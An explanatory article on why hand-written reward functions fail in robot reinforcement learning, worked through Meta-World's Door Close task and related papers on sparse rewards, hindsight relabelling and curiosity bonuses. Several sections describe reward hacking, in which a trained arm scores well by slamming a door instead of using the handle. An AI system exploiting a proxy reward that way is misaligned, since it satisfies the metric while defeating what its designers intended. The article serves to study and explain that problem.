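# Why hand-designed reward functions fail for robot tasks: the case of the slammed door

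## How a reward function tells a robot what to do

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result with a number, and a training program adjusts the machine so that its later actions earn higher numbers. Roboticists use this method for movements that are hard to program directly, such as grasping unfamiliar objects or walking. The reward function provides most of the robot's instructions. If it leaves out part of what its designer meant, training can produce a robot that scores well in an unwanted way, like the simulated arm that shut a door by slamming into it instead of grasping the handle.

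A robot has no ready-made score like the one a video game usually provides, as Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so somebody has to write its reward function. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common practice, in which an engineer writes the function by hand, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and revises the function after each round.

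### An arm in front of an open door

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks that all use the same model of robot arm. In one of them, the arm must close an open door. The door turns on a hinge, and its position can vary between attempts.

The **state** is the condition of the arm and the door at one moment: where the hand is, how far open the door is, and how fast both are moving. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) considers a state complete if, given that state and the next action, knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what happens next.

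Robots rarely have access to all of that. They work from an **observation**, which is whatever the sensors or the simulator provide. In Meta-World the observation consists of 39 numbers, which McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) list in *Meta-World+*, a revision of the benchmark. Eighteen of them give the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, and the position and orientation of up to two objects. Another eighteen give the same measurements from the moment before, and the last three give the position of the goal. The earlier measurements are useful because a single reading of a half-open door looks the same whether the door is still or swinging.

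An **action** is what the robot does next. Here it consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three set how far and in which direction the hand should move, and one controls the gripper.

The **policy** is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and a small one is enough for a single simulated task. The larger of the networks that Yu and colleagues trained on individual tasks has two hidden layers of 256 units. Vision-language-action models are much larger policies, pre-trained on many demonstrations, that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. During training, a policy typically produces a range of likely actions, and the program draws one at random. This randomness provides **exploration**, in which the arm tries movements whose results are not yet known and so first finds a reward.

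An **episode** is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit, which Yu and colleagues set at 500 time steps. At every step the reward function produces one number, the **reward**, and the **return** is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The starting positions and random draws differ between episodes, so the goal of training is to maximize the average return.

Most projects count later rewards for less, a practice called discounting. With r₀ for the reward at the first step, r₁ for the reward at the next, and so on, the discounted return is

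G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.99. That looks close to no discount at all, but it compounds. A reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps adds about 0.61 to the return, after 200 steps about 0.13, and at the very end of a 500-step episode less than 0.01. An arm that closes the door early therefore earns far more than one that closes it late, even if the designer never gave a thought to speed. Lee accordingly counts the discount factor as part of the objective.

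### How trial and error changes the policy

At first the network's settings are arbitrary and the arm moves more or less at random. The training program runs a batch of episodes and records every observation, action and reward. For each action, it adds up the discounted rewards that came afterwards to get the action's return. It leaves out earlier rewards because the action cannot have caused them. The program then changes the network slightly, so that actions followed by a high return become more likely in similar situations and those followed by a low return become less likely. It discards the batch, collects a new one with the updated network, and repeats the process many times.

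Lee sets out the simplest version of the procedure, an algorithm called REINFORCE. Its update is

θ ← θ + α · average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the network's settings and α for the size of the adjustment. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability, or strictly the probability density, that the policy gives to the action aₜ in the state sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm, written with ∇, is the direction in which to shift the settings to make that action more likely. Gₜ, the return from that step onward, scales the shift and reverses it if the return is negative.

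Suppose the hand starts from the same position in two episodes. In one, it moves towards the door and the return is 3. In the other, it moves upwards into empty air and the return is 1. Both returns are positive, so the bare formula pushes up the probability of both movements, but it pushes three times as hard for the movement towards the door. Practical algorithms first subtract a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the policy's average return from that state. With a baseline of 2, the push is +1 for the movement towards the door and −1 for the movement into the air. Other algorithms learn to estimate the return for every possible action and shift the policy towards the actions with the best estimates, so they also make actions that lead to a higher return more likely.

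The method assigns credit crudely. If the door closes at step 90, a pointless twitch at step 12 shares the credit, and such errors average out only over many episodes. Lee notes that similar starting positions can lead to very different returns because of contacts, sensor noise or the exploratory actions themselves.

The update also doesn't require derivatives of the reward function or the door's physics. It uses only the reward at each step, so the designer can choose almost any formula. But if a gentle push and a hard blow have the same return, the update reinforces them equally. A designer who cares about the difference has to make the reward reflect it.

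### Two rewards for one door

The simplest reward for the door is a **sparse reward**, which is given only when the task is done. The robot gets 1 at the step when the door shuts, which also ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. *Support2Sim* (2026), which trains simulated robots to pick up and place objects, uses a variant that gives 1 only if the success test holds at the final step of the episode. With that variant, the robot would get the same reward for closing the door at step 50 as at step 450, so it would no longer gain anything by closing the door sooner.

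A **dense reward** pays at every step for measurable signs of progress. For the door it could give more points the smaller the door's angle and the nearer the hand is to the handle. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use the mirror image of this task, opening a door, to show what the designer then has to do, which is to squeeze several aims into one number. A simple way to write it is

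reward = −(door angle) − w × (distance from hand to handle)

with the angle in radians and the distance in metres. The best possible score at any step is 0, for a shut door with the hand at the handle. The weight w sets an exchange rate. If w is 1, bringing the hand 10 centimetres closer to the handle is worth as much as closing the door by about 6 degrees. If w is 10, the same 10 centimetres are worth about 57 degrees of door, and an arm that parks its hand at the handle of a wide-open door has already collected much of what the formula offers. Nothing in the task "close the door" settles which weight is right.

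Adding rewards for intermediate progress so that the robot learns faster is called **shaping**. The term for the hand is a clear example, since the designer presumably cares where the hand is only because a hand near the handle is in a good position to close the door. The formula rewards being near the handle, but it has no term for holding it or for how hard the door hits its frame.

Both rewards assume that something can measure the door. A simulator already has the door's angle. On a real robot, someone has to fit a sensor or build a vision system to measure it, and Ibarz and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to learning from camera images. The contents of the reward therefore depend partly on what the designer can easily measure.

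### Intended task, proxy reward, success measure, behaviour

A person who talks loosely about "the task" may mean any of four things, and arguments about badly behaved robots often slide between them.

The **intended task** is what the designer wants done and how, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For the door, it might be to take the handle and swing the door shut at a moderate speed without damaging the hinges. A person asked to shut the door wouldn't need to be told most of this.

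The **proxy reward** is the formula actually used to stand in for the intended task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for a reward function that captures the designer's preferences and r̂ for the approximation that the agent optimises, because preferences are too complex to write out exactly. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) makes a similar distinction between an "ideal specification" and a "design specification", terms it takes from Ortega and Maini, and includes the training environment and the learning algorithm in what the designer specifies. So if the simulated door hinge can take any blow without damage, the designer has in effect told the robot that blows do no harm.

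One intended task can have many proxies. McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World had acquired two dense reward functions for each task over the years. For picking up an object and placing it, both functions use the same object and goal, but the older one starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step at success, while the newer one runs from 0 to 10.

The **success measure** is the yes-or-no test by which a benchmark counts an episode as solved. Yu and colleagues introduced one for each task because the size of a reward does not directly show how well a policy is doing. Typically, the object must come within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. Someone has to choose this test too, including when the condition must hold. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts a Meta-World episode as solved only if the condition holds at the last time step. If a door swings shut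 at step 80, bounces off the frame and stands ajar at step 500, the episode fails under this rule but would succeed under one that accepts success at any time step.

The reward and the success test may differ slightly. In *Support2Sim*, the dense reward has a stage for lifting an object by 4 centimetres, but the separate success test requires a lift of 5 centimetres and a grasp that holds for a second. The two can also match, as when a sparse reward is given whenever the success test is met. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) uses this kind of reward, with small penalties for fast joint movements and abrupt changes of action. Its test for grasping a bottle is that the bottle reaches a height of 0.25 metres. Matching the reward to the success test doesn't ensure that either matches the intended task, since a bottle held upside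 down at that height would also pass.

The **behaviour** is what the trained policy does, and a person has to watch the policy to find out. Suppose one policy knocks the door shut in 40 steps and another grasps the handle and closes it in 120. With the sparse reward that ends the episode and a discount factor of 0.99, the first gets a return of about 0.67 and the second about 0.30. Both pass a test of whether the door is shut. If the designer wanted the robot to use the handle, only the second policy did the job, even though its return is lower.

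**Reward hacking**, or exploiting the reward, is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended task. The intended task may never have been written down, so two people can watch the same episode and disagree about whether it shows reward hacking.

### Views on how to give a robot its task

Many recent projects reward only the outcome, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), and rely on training to find a way to achieve it. Designers who prefer to guide the robot step by step write a dense reward, which gives the robot useful signals long before it first completes the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations for which the designer wrote it. Hejna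 and Sadigh instead ask people to compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that replaces the written formula. *RDA* (2026) uses a language model to write the reward function.

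## The door-closing example: what the reward pays for and what the robot did

The weighted door reward above is a teaching example. Meta-World calls this task Door Close, and its own reward measures slightly different things, in ways that matter for the slam. Meta-World still offers two sets of reward functions, and the formula below comes from the second. Papers that report results on environments with names ending in "-v2" use that set, according to *Reward Functions*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Meta-World.

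### The Door Close formula

At each time step the robot receives

reward = 6D + 3H, if the door is 0.05 or more from its closed position

reward = 10, if the door is nearer than that

Distances are in metres, so the threshold is 5 centimetres. The program tracks the door by its handle, so "the door's position" is where the handle is now, and the closed position is where the handle should end up. D and H are scores between 0 and 1. D measures how near the handle is to the closed position, and H measures how near the robot's hand is to that same point. D is therefore worth up to 6 points a step, and H up to 3.

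Both scores follow a bell curve. For the door it is

D = 0.1^(((d − 0.05) / m)²)

where d is the handle's distance from its closed position and m is a fall-off distance that the program works out from the starting layout. When d is 0.05 the exponent is zero and D is 1. When the handle is a further distance m away, D has dropped to 0.1. If m were 30 centimetres, a handle 20 centimetres from its closed position would have a D of about 0.56, worth 3.4 points, and one 35 centimetres away would earn only 0.6. H has the same shape with its own settings.

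The hand's score depends on its distance from the handle's closed position, not from where the handle is now. An arm could hold its hand there, leave the door wide open and collect about 3 points a step. To earn much more, it has to move the door, and sweeping the door along in front of the hand raises D and H together. Once the handle is within 5 centimetres of its closed position, the reward of 10 replaces the other terms, and the hand's position no longer affects the reward.

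The reward formula has no terms for grasping, speed or contact force. The robot observes how far its gripper is open, and one of its four action numbers controls the gripper, but the formula uses neither. The program could also estimate the door's speed from two successive positions of the handle, but the formula doesn't include it. Knocking the door shut with a closed gripper therefore earns the same reward as grasping the handle and guiding the door closed, at every step where the door and the hand are in the same positions.

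The simulator could supply some of the missing information. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) divides Meta-World tasks into stages and lists a code condition for each. For Sweep Into, in which the arm moves a cube into a hole, the first condition checks whether the gripper is open and whether it is touching the cube. For Door Close, the conditions check only a position score and whether the door is within 0.08 of its target. In the written description of the first Door Close stage, the arm grabs the handle, but a policy could pass that stage without doing so.

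Other researchers describe the same task differently. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as closing the door "by pushing the door's handle". In *Spatial Policy* (2025), which rates the task as easy, the robot has to push into the grip area of the handle and then push the door shut. McLean and colleagues group Door Close with tasks that involve applying force to an object, such as closing a drawer, and not with those that require a grasp. Three of these four descriptions mention the handle, but only one requires a grasp. A robot that trains on the formula alone receives none of these descriptions.

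*ManiSkill* (2021), another benchmark of simulated manipulation, uses a more detailed reward for opening a cabinet door, with three stages. The robot first earns reward for bringing its gripper close to the handle. The opening angle starts to count only when the gripper is near enough to the door. Once the door is open far enough, the robot loses reward in proportion to the door's speed, because the designers wanted the scene to be still at the end. This reward doesn't require a grasp either, but a robot that flung the door open would lose reward in the last stage.

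### Why the slam earns more

Suppose two policies are trained on Door Close, with round numbers made up for illustration. Each episode lasts 500 steps, and both policies earn about 3 points a step until the door is shut. One policy slams the door at step 20, while the other takes the handle and closes it carefully at step 80.

The slam returns 20 × 3 + 480 × 10 = 4,860. The careful close returns 80 × 3 + 420 × 10 = 4,440. The 420-point difference comes from the 60 steps in which the slammed door is already shut and the carefully closed door is not, each of which adds 7 points.

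Discounting widens the gap because the slam earns its extra points early. The table also shows the figures for a sparse reward of 1 when the door shuts, at which point the episode ends.

| Reward and discount | Slam at step 20 | Careful close at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Door Close reward, no discount | 4,860 | 4,440 |
| Door Close reward, discount factor 0.99 | 866 | 607 |
| Sparse reward, no discount | 1 | 1 |
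| Sparse reward, discount factor 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Without a discount, the slam earns about 9 per cent more reward than the careful close, and with one it earns about 43 per cent more. Only the undiscounted sparse reward gives both the same total. The Door Close reward gives a higher total for closing the door sooner, even without a discount, because the robot starts collecting 10-point rewards when the door shuts.

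The slam would still earn more if the careful policy averaged well above the assumed 3 points a step while closing the door. The slam collects 660 points in the first 80 steps. To match that before its own door shuts, the careful policy would have to average 8.25 points a step, though it starts from an open door and can earn at most 9 just before the door closes. Any policy that shuts the door sooner and keeps it shut gains more than 1 point for each step it saves. For the careful close to win in this example, a penalty for hitting the door would have to take more than 420 points from the slam, without discounting, which is what the robot earns in 42 steps with the door shut.

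The reward penalises a slam if the door bounces back open, but not for the force of the blow. The robot gets its 10 points only while the handle is within 5 centimetres of the closed position, so if the door bounces off its frame, the robot loses 7 points for each step the door stays ajar. The door would have to stay ajar for more than 60 steps to cancel the slam's advantage in points.

The totals also depend on the episode continuing after the door shuts. If each episode ended at the first success, the slam would score about 70 points and the careful close about 250, while an arm that hovered for 500 steps and never shut the door would score 1,500. The same formula would then reward delay. A designer therefore needs to know when the episode ends, as well as the formula, to tell which behaviour is favoured.

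Meta-World's success measure is more lenient than its reward. An episode counts as solved when the handle is within 8 centimetres of its closed position, while the full reward requires it to be within 5. The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* specifies that the robot succeeds if it meets the success condition at any point in the episode, and that researchers should judge it by its success rate, not its reward. A door that bounces back open therefore still counts as closed, and slamming the door and closing it carefully both score 100 per cent.

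### Where to push a door

A door turns on its hinge, so the effect of a push depends on where it lands. For a push at right angles to the door, the turning effect, or torque, is

τ = F × r

where F is the force and r is the distance from the hinge to the point of contact. The door's angular acceleration is this torque divided by the door's moment of inertia, which is the same wherever the hand pushes. Suppose the door is 40 centimetres wide. A force of 5 newtons at the free edge, the side opposite the hinge, gives a torque of 2 newton-metres. At 10 centimetres from the hinge, the arm would need 20 newtons for the same effect.

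The free edge gives the most leverage because it is the farthest place from the hinge that the arm can push. A corner on that side is equally good, since height doesn't affect r. The corner is only an illustration, though, because Hejna and Sadigh, who ran the slammed-door experiment, write that the arm slams into the door but don't say where it hits.

Pushing the edge of a door takes less precision than using the handle. This explains why an arm would ignore the handle better than leverage does, because handles usually sit close to the free edge too. To use the handle, the arm has to bring an open gripper around it, close the gripper, and keep hold while the handle moves along an arc. A policy that tries actions at random will rarely do all of that in order. The edge is a long target, and almost any contact with it in the right direction moves the door and immediately raises the reward.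 Training then makes that movement more likely, so the arm may be shutting the door reliably before it has ever held the handle.

Pushing at the edge also has a drawback, because the hand must travel further. Over a quarter turn, the edge of this door travels about 63 centimetres, while a point 10 centimetres from the hinge travels only 16. An arm with strength to spare could therefore turn the door with less hand movement by pushing nearer the hinge. A slam partly avoids this trade-off between force and distance, because the arm gives the door some speed and, if the hinge has little friction, the door covers the rest of the distance by itself.

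### What Hejna and Sadigh set out to do

The door-closing example is a side result of Hejna and Sadigh's work on training a robot from a person's judgments without wearing the person out. PEBBLE, the best earlier method for training a reward model on comparisons of clips, needed tens of thousands of answers for some Meta-World tasks, including 25,000 for opening a drawer. That is too many for a person to answer, so researchers mostly used a program that compared the two clips' scores under the task's hand-written reward.

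Their method, Few-Shot, first trains the reward model on comparisons from ten other Meta-World tasks. It uses meta-learning, which looks for network settings that need only a few adjustments to fit a new task. While the robot practises the new task, the person answers a handful of questions at intervals. After each round, the program resets the reward model to its pre-trained settings and refits it to all the answers so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trains the policy on the model's rewards.

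In the first test, a program answered the comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh used six tasks left out of the pre-training and allowed one-twentieth of the largest number of comparisons that PEBBLE had used, which came to 200 for Door Close and 2,500 for Sweep Into. Over five training runs per task, their Few-Shot robots solved almost all the tasks close to 100 per cent of the time. On every task except pressing a button, they matched robots that Soft Actor-Critic had trained directly on the hand-written reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers, and with twenty times as many it did no better than Few-Shot. On three of the tasks, Few-Shot did nearly as well with half its allotted comparisons.

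The twentyfold saving covers only the questions about the new task. For pre-training, the program generated 1.5 million comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks, and labelled them with those tasks' hand-written rewards. Few-Shot therefore still relies on hand-written rewards from ten old tasks to save a person's time on a new one. This is worthwhile for a laboratory that already has the old tasks. The reward model also carries over any patterns those tasks have in common.

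The head start also helped outside Meta-World. In a simulated running task, where a two-legged "cheetah" has to hold a set speed, Few-Shot needed about 100 comparisons to reach a level of performance that PEBBLE did not come near with 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with one that learns from examples of success instead of comparisons. That method learned the running task more slowly and performed worse in the end, even with examples from an expert policy.

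They then moved policies trained in simulation onto a real Franka Panda arm. When the arm had to reach a target, its hand ended on average about 6 centimetres away with Few-Shot and between 10 and 13 with PEBBLE. When it had to push a block to one of two goals, the average errors for the two goals were 19 and 6 centimetres with Few-Shot and 28 and 17 with PEBBLE. Few-Shot was more accurate in each case, but its average errors still exceeded the paper's thresholds for success, 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

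### The test with a person

The slammed door comes from a smaller test, in which a person answered the questions. The only user in the Meta-World trials already knew both the method and the benchmark. This user trained policies on four tasks in a fixed order: moving a point to a goal, reaching with a simple two-jointed arm, closing a window, and closing the door. Each task had four training runs side by side, two with PEBBLE and two with Few-Shot. Each run was limited to 64 comparisons for the window and 100 for the door. The user took about 45 minutes to answer the questions for the window and about an hour for the door, including waiting for the robots to practise.

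Each question showed two clips of 25 time steps, with every other frame left out. Many pairs were hard to judge because PEBBLE and Few-Shot both select pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and such pairs can look identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the user skip questions and chose half of the pairs at random. On the two Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer of Few-Shot's questions and answered them more accurately, perhaps because the clips were easier to tell apart. In one example from the middle of the door training, Few-Shot's pair showed a fully closed door and an open one, while the door in PEBBLE's pair was at most partly closed.

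Hejna and Sadigh counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with the task's hand-written reward. If a user had preferred a clip of a gentle approach to a clip of a blow that shut the door sooner, that answer would have counted as a mistake. In a separate trial with four users on the reaching task, Few-Shot beat PEBBLE for all four, but its results began to decline when fewer than about 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the hand-written reward.

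PEBBLE, whose reward model was not pre-trained on earlier tasks, failed completely on the window task but made real progress on the door. Hejna and Sadigh's explanation is that Door Close can probably be "trivially solved by slamming the robot arm into the door". Their own reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle before closing the door. In discussing their method's limitations, they give Door Close as a case where pre-training "over-regularized" the reward model, keeping it too close to what it had learned from earlier tasks.

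Hejna and Sadigh treat the slam as a shortcut that made the task easy, and the preference for grasping as an obstacle. They do not describe the slam as misbehavior or complain about the state of the door. They scored the Door Close policies with Meta-World's success test, which counts a slam that shuts the door as a success.

### How much the slam can bear

The explanation is plausible and fits both the formula and the leverage argument. But it was offered after the fact, qualified with "likely", for a difference between two tasks with two PEBBLE runs each. Hejna and Sadigh report success rates for these runs, but not how hard the arm hit the door or whether it touched the handle.

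The comparison between door and window has other weaknesses. The door runs had 100 comparisons and the window runs had 64, so PEBBLE got over 50% more feedback on the task where it did better. The user also did the door task last, after answering questions on three other tasks. Either difference could account for some of the progress. To separate these effects from that of the slam, researchers would have to repeat the test with equal numbers of comparisons and the order reversed, and record the contact between arm and door.

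In the human test, the PEBBLE runs trained robots with a reward model that learned from one person's choices between clips, with no pre-training on other tasks. They did not use the hand-written reward for training. So if those robots slammed the door, it was not because an engineer wrote a reward for closing it and forgot to mention the handle. The paper invites that reading to some extent, because Hejna and Sadigh warn in their introduction that robots exploit hand-designed dense rewards, with potentially hazardous results.

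The hand-written reward would also give a robot trained directly on it an incentive to slam the door. Its formula gives a slam that stays shut at least as much reward as a careful close, and more if the slam is quicker. Hejna and Sadigh did train robots on this reward, as the standard for their own method to reach, but they report how often those robots succeeded and not how they closed the door. The slam in their paper came from a learned reward, so the case against the hand-written reward rests on its formula rather than on observed behavior.

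A learned reward could end up with the same gap. The user saw about a dozen frames at a time and chose one clip from each pair. If one clip showed the door nearly shut and the other showed it half open, most people would pick the first, whatever the arm did to get it there. A hundred answers like that would teach a reward model that closed doors are good, but very little about handles. Few-Shot's reward model did favour the handle, according to the paper, but it learned that preference from ten other tasks, not from the user's answers about this door.

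## Pay only for the outcome: why the reward may never be found

A designer had to choose the weights and distances in the Door Close formula, and any of them could be wrong. Rewarding only a shut door avoids most of those choices. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto similarly recommend in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, using the reward to specify what the machine should achieve, not how. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that also earns points for capturing pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

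A sparse reward is also simple to write. For stacking one brick on another, it needs only a test for whether one brick sits on the other. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier project that trained a robot on this task with a formula of five fairly complicated terms, which needed careful weighting. Writing such a formula takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and the designer has to know roughly what a good solution looks like.

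A sparse reward also gives no partial credit. The arm that scored points under the Door Close formula for hovering beside an open door would now score nothing. And if the designer uses the benchmark's success test as the reward, training optimizes exactly what the benchmark measures.

A sparse reward removes the robot's incentive to stop short of the goal, but it still rewards reaching the goal in an unwanted way. The robot can earn the reward by slamming the door, for example, since a slammed door counts as shut.

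### When every attempt scores the same

A robot can learn from a sparse reward only if it sometimes succeeds. In the REINFORCE update, the return scales each adjustment to the policy. If the door never opens, every return is 0, so the network doesn't change. Some designers subtract 1 point per step until the robot succeeds. But if every episode fails, they all have the same negative return, and subtracting the baseline cancels it. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) says that these algorithms depend on variation in the rewards they encounter, which random exploration is unlikely to uncover when the goal is hard to reach.

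The effect is easy to see in the update that Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, use to train vision-language-action models. The robot makes eight attempts from the same starting situation, and each attempt gets a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Every action in an attempt then gets the weight

weight = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

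If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Actions in the two successful attempts get a weight of about +1.73 and become more likely, while those in the six failures get about −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight fail, R equals the average in every attempt, so the update makes no action more or less likely.

How long a robot takes to succeed for the first time depends on how many steps it must get right in a row. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), a simulated hand must open a latched door. Friction and a constant torque keep the door closed, and the hand gets no explicit information about the latch, so it has to learn about the latch by handling the door.

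Suppose an arm facing such a door moves at random. It reaches the handle in 1 of 10 episodes, and in 1 of 20 of those it gets a grasp. It then turns the handle far enough 1 time in 50, and having done that, it pulls the door open 1 time in 10. These chances are invented, but they show how quickly the odds worsen:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00001

That is one success per 100,000 episodes. At 30 seconds an episode, a real arm running day and night would need about 35 days, on average, to open the door once. The chance of no success at all in 100,000 episodes is about 37 per cent. One success changes the policy only slightly, so the next might also take weeks.

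Simulation shortens the wait. A thousand simulated arms running at normal speed would get through 100,000 episodes in 50 minutes. But adding two more steps to the task, with chances of 0.05 and 0.02, would bring the wait back to about 35 days. The calculation also assumes that every arm tries something different. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary exploration stops benefiting from more simulated robots because they keep sampling the same narrow range of situations.

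Shutting an unlatched door is much easier to discover. Suppose random movement knocks it shut in 1 of 20 episodes. To close it by the handle, the arm has to reach the handle, grasp it and swing the door. If the chances of those steps are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, the arm completes all three in 1 of 2,000 episodes. It would slam the door about 100 times before it first used the handle, and each slam would make slamming more likely. Soon the arm would be trying mostly small variations on the slam, and it might never grasp the handle. Because the arm finds the slam first, this would happen even with an undiscounted sparse reward, which gives the slam and the careful close the same return.

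A robot can learn from a reward given only for success if the first success isn't too rare. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a real robot hand learned to turn a valve in 7.4 hours and to flip a box in 4.1 hours, using rewards that rose continuously with progress. Learning to open a door took 15.6 hours. The hand earned a reward only when the door opened, and its performance fluctuated during training, but it ended with an average success rate of 100 per cent. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so the sparse reward may not account for all of the extra time.

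### Relabelling failed attempts

Andrychowicz and colleagues found a way to learn from failures by treating them as successes at a different goal. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned something about hitting that spot.

Their method, Hindsight Experience Replay, uses a policy that takes the goal as one of its inputs. Suppose the robot has to push a box to point A, but the box ends up at point B. The program stores the episode with A as the goal and a reward of −1 at every step. It then stores a second copy with the same movements but with B as the goal, and recalculates the rewards so that a step that leaves the box at B gets 0. This is valid because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the box responds. From the second copy, the policy can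 learn how to get a box to B. After many episodes with different accidental endpoints, it can learn to reach A as well, even if the box has never been there.

The learning algorithm must be able to use old episodes, including ones the robot recorded while pursuing another goal. Many algorithms can do this, but REINFORCE can't, because it discards each batch after one update.

The paper's simplest demonstration uses a row of bits instead of a robot. Each bit is 0 or 1, and an action flips one of them. The program gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern, and it has as many steps as there are bits. A row of 13 bits has 8,192 possible patterns, and a row of 40 has about a trillion. DQN, a standard algorithm, could solve the task with up to 13 bits on its own and with up to 50 when it relabelled its failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for visiting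 new patterns wouldn't have helped, because the program already sees plenty of different patterns and there are too many to search.

They then trained a simulated arm on three tasks with a yes-or-no reward. It had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, and pick up a box and move it to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the algorithm solved none of the tasks, and even with a bonus for rarely visited states it made only some progress on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same episode, and the arm came close to perfect at sliding only with these.

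To help the robot learn to pick up the box, the researchers recorded a single state in which the gripper already held it, and started half of the training episodes from that state. They later found this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. When they moved the trained policy to a real arm, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all 5.

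They also tested dense rewards, replacing the sparse yes-or-no reward with several formulas based on the object's distance from its goal. Some penalised the distance at each step, and others rewarded the robot for reducing it. The robot solved none of the three tasks under these rewards, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances didn't help, and neither did adding a term that rewarded the gripper for moving towards the object.

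Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewards based on distance can fail. First, a distance formula is very different from the success test, which checks only whether the object is within a certain radius of the goal at the end. Second, the formula penalizes an arm that can't yet push accurately, because it often moves the box the wrong way. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

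The comparison shows that a crude distance reward can do worse than a sparse one, but it doesn't show how a carefully built dense reward would do. The dense reward formulas tested were simple, and the paper acknowledges that successful projects on difficult manipulation tasks usually used more complicated ones. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, asked for a further test on a task where shaping alone was known to work well.

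For a door, the goal could be an angle. If the arm bumps the door from 60 degrees open to 40, relabelling turns the episode into an example of how to move a door to 40 degrees. Relabelling would be much less useful for a latched door, because until the handle turns, every episode ends with the door at 0 degrees and the robot learns only how to leave it shut. The designer could add the handle's angle to the goal, but would have to know in advance that the handle matters. Relabelling also treats a hard knock and a gentle push as equally good examples if both leave the door at 40 degrees.

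### Paying for novelty

Another remedy is to give the robot a bonus for getting into unfamiliar situations, an approach called curiosity or intrinsic motivation. In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks* (2023), Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues used it to teach a robot to open latched doors. The robot has four wheeled legs and balances on two while using the other two as arms. It earned +1 for every time step at which the door stood between about 86 and 120 degrees open. Other terms rewarded it for standing upright and moving smoothly, but only the +1 reward and the curiosity bonus concerned the door.

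The bonus comes from two very small neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, so it assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. The second is trained to predict that number in the situations the robot has already visited. The bonus is the size of the second network's error, which is large in new situations and shrinks as the robot returns to them.

In a typical successful run, the robot first learned to stand and then began to play with the door handle, because that raised the bonus. Next it opened the door slightly while still working the handle. Eventually it opened the door far enough to earn the task reward, and from then on it concentrated on that reward.

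Schwarke and colleagues ran each version of the reward ten times on three simulated tasks, which were pushing a door open, pulling a door open, and moving a package from a table to a bin. The table shows how many of the ten runs ended with a success rate above 25 per cent. The ranges cover three sizes of bonus.

| Reward | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward without a bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
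| Bonus based on everything the robot observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus based on selected measurements | 5–7 | 2–4 | 4–8 |
| Simple dense reward | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the robot learned to stand still. The simple dense reward for approaching the handle, turning it and opening the door was the most reliable choice for the push door. It failed on the two harder tasks, but Schwarke and colleagues describe it as a basic version that took about as much engineering as their own method, so a more elaborate one might have done better.

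The second and third rows differ only in what the bonus measures. For the doors, Schwarke and colleagues chose the angles of the hinge and the handle, how fast each was moving, and the robot's distance from the handle. So the robot played with the handle partly because they had decided that the handle was worth exploring. Choosing these measurements takes less work than writing and weighting a dense reward, but it still gives the robot a hint about how to open the door. The bonus also rewards the robot before it finishes the task, which a sparse reward was supposed to avoid. The bonus never disappears completely. This caused no trouble in these experiments, but they suggest lowering the bonus's weight over time if it does.

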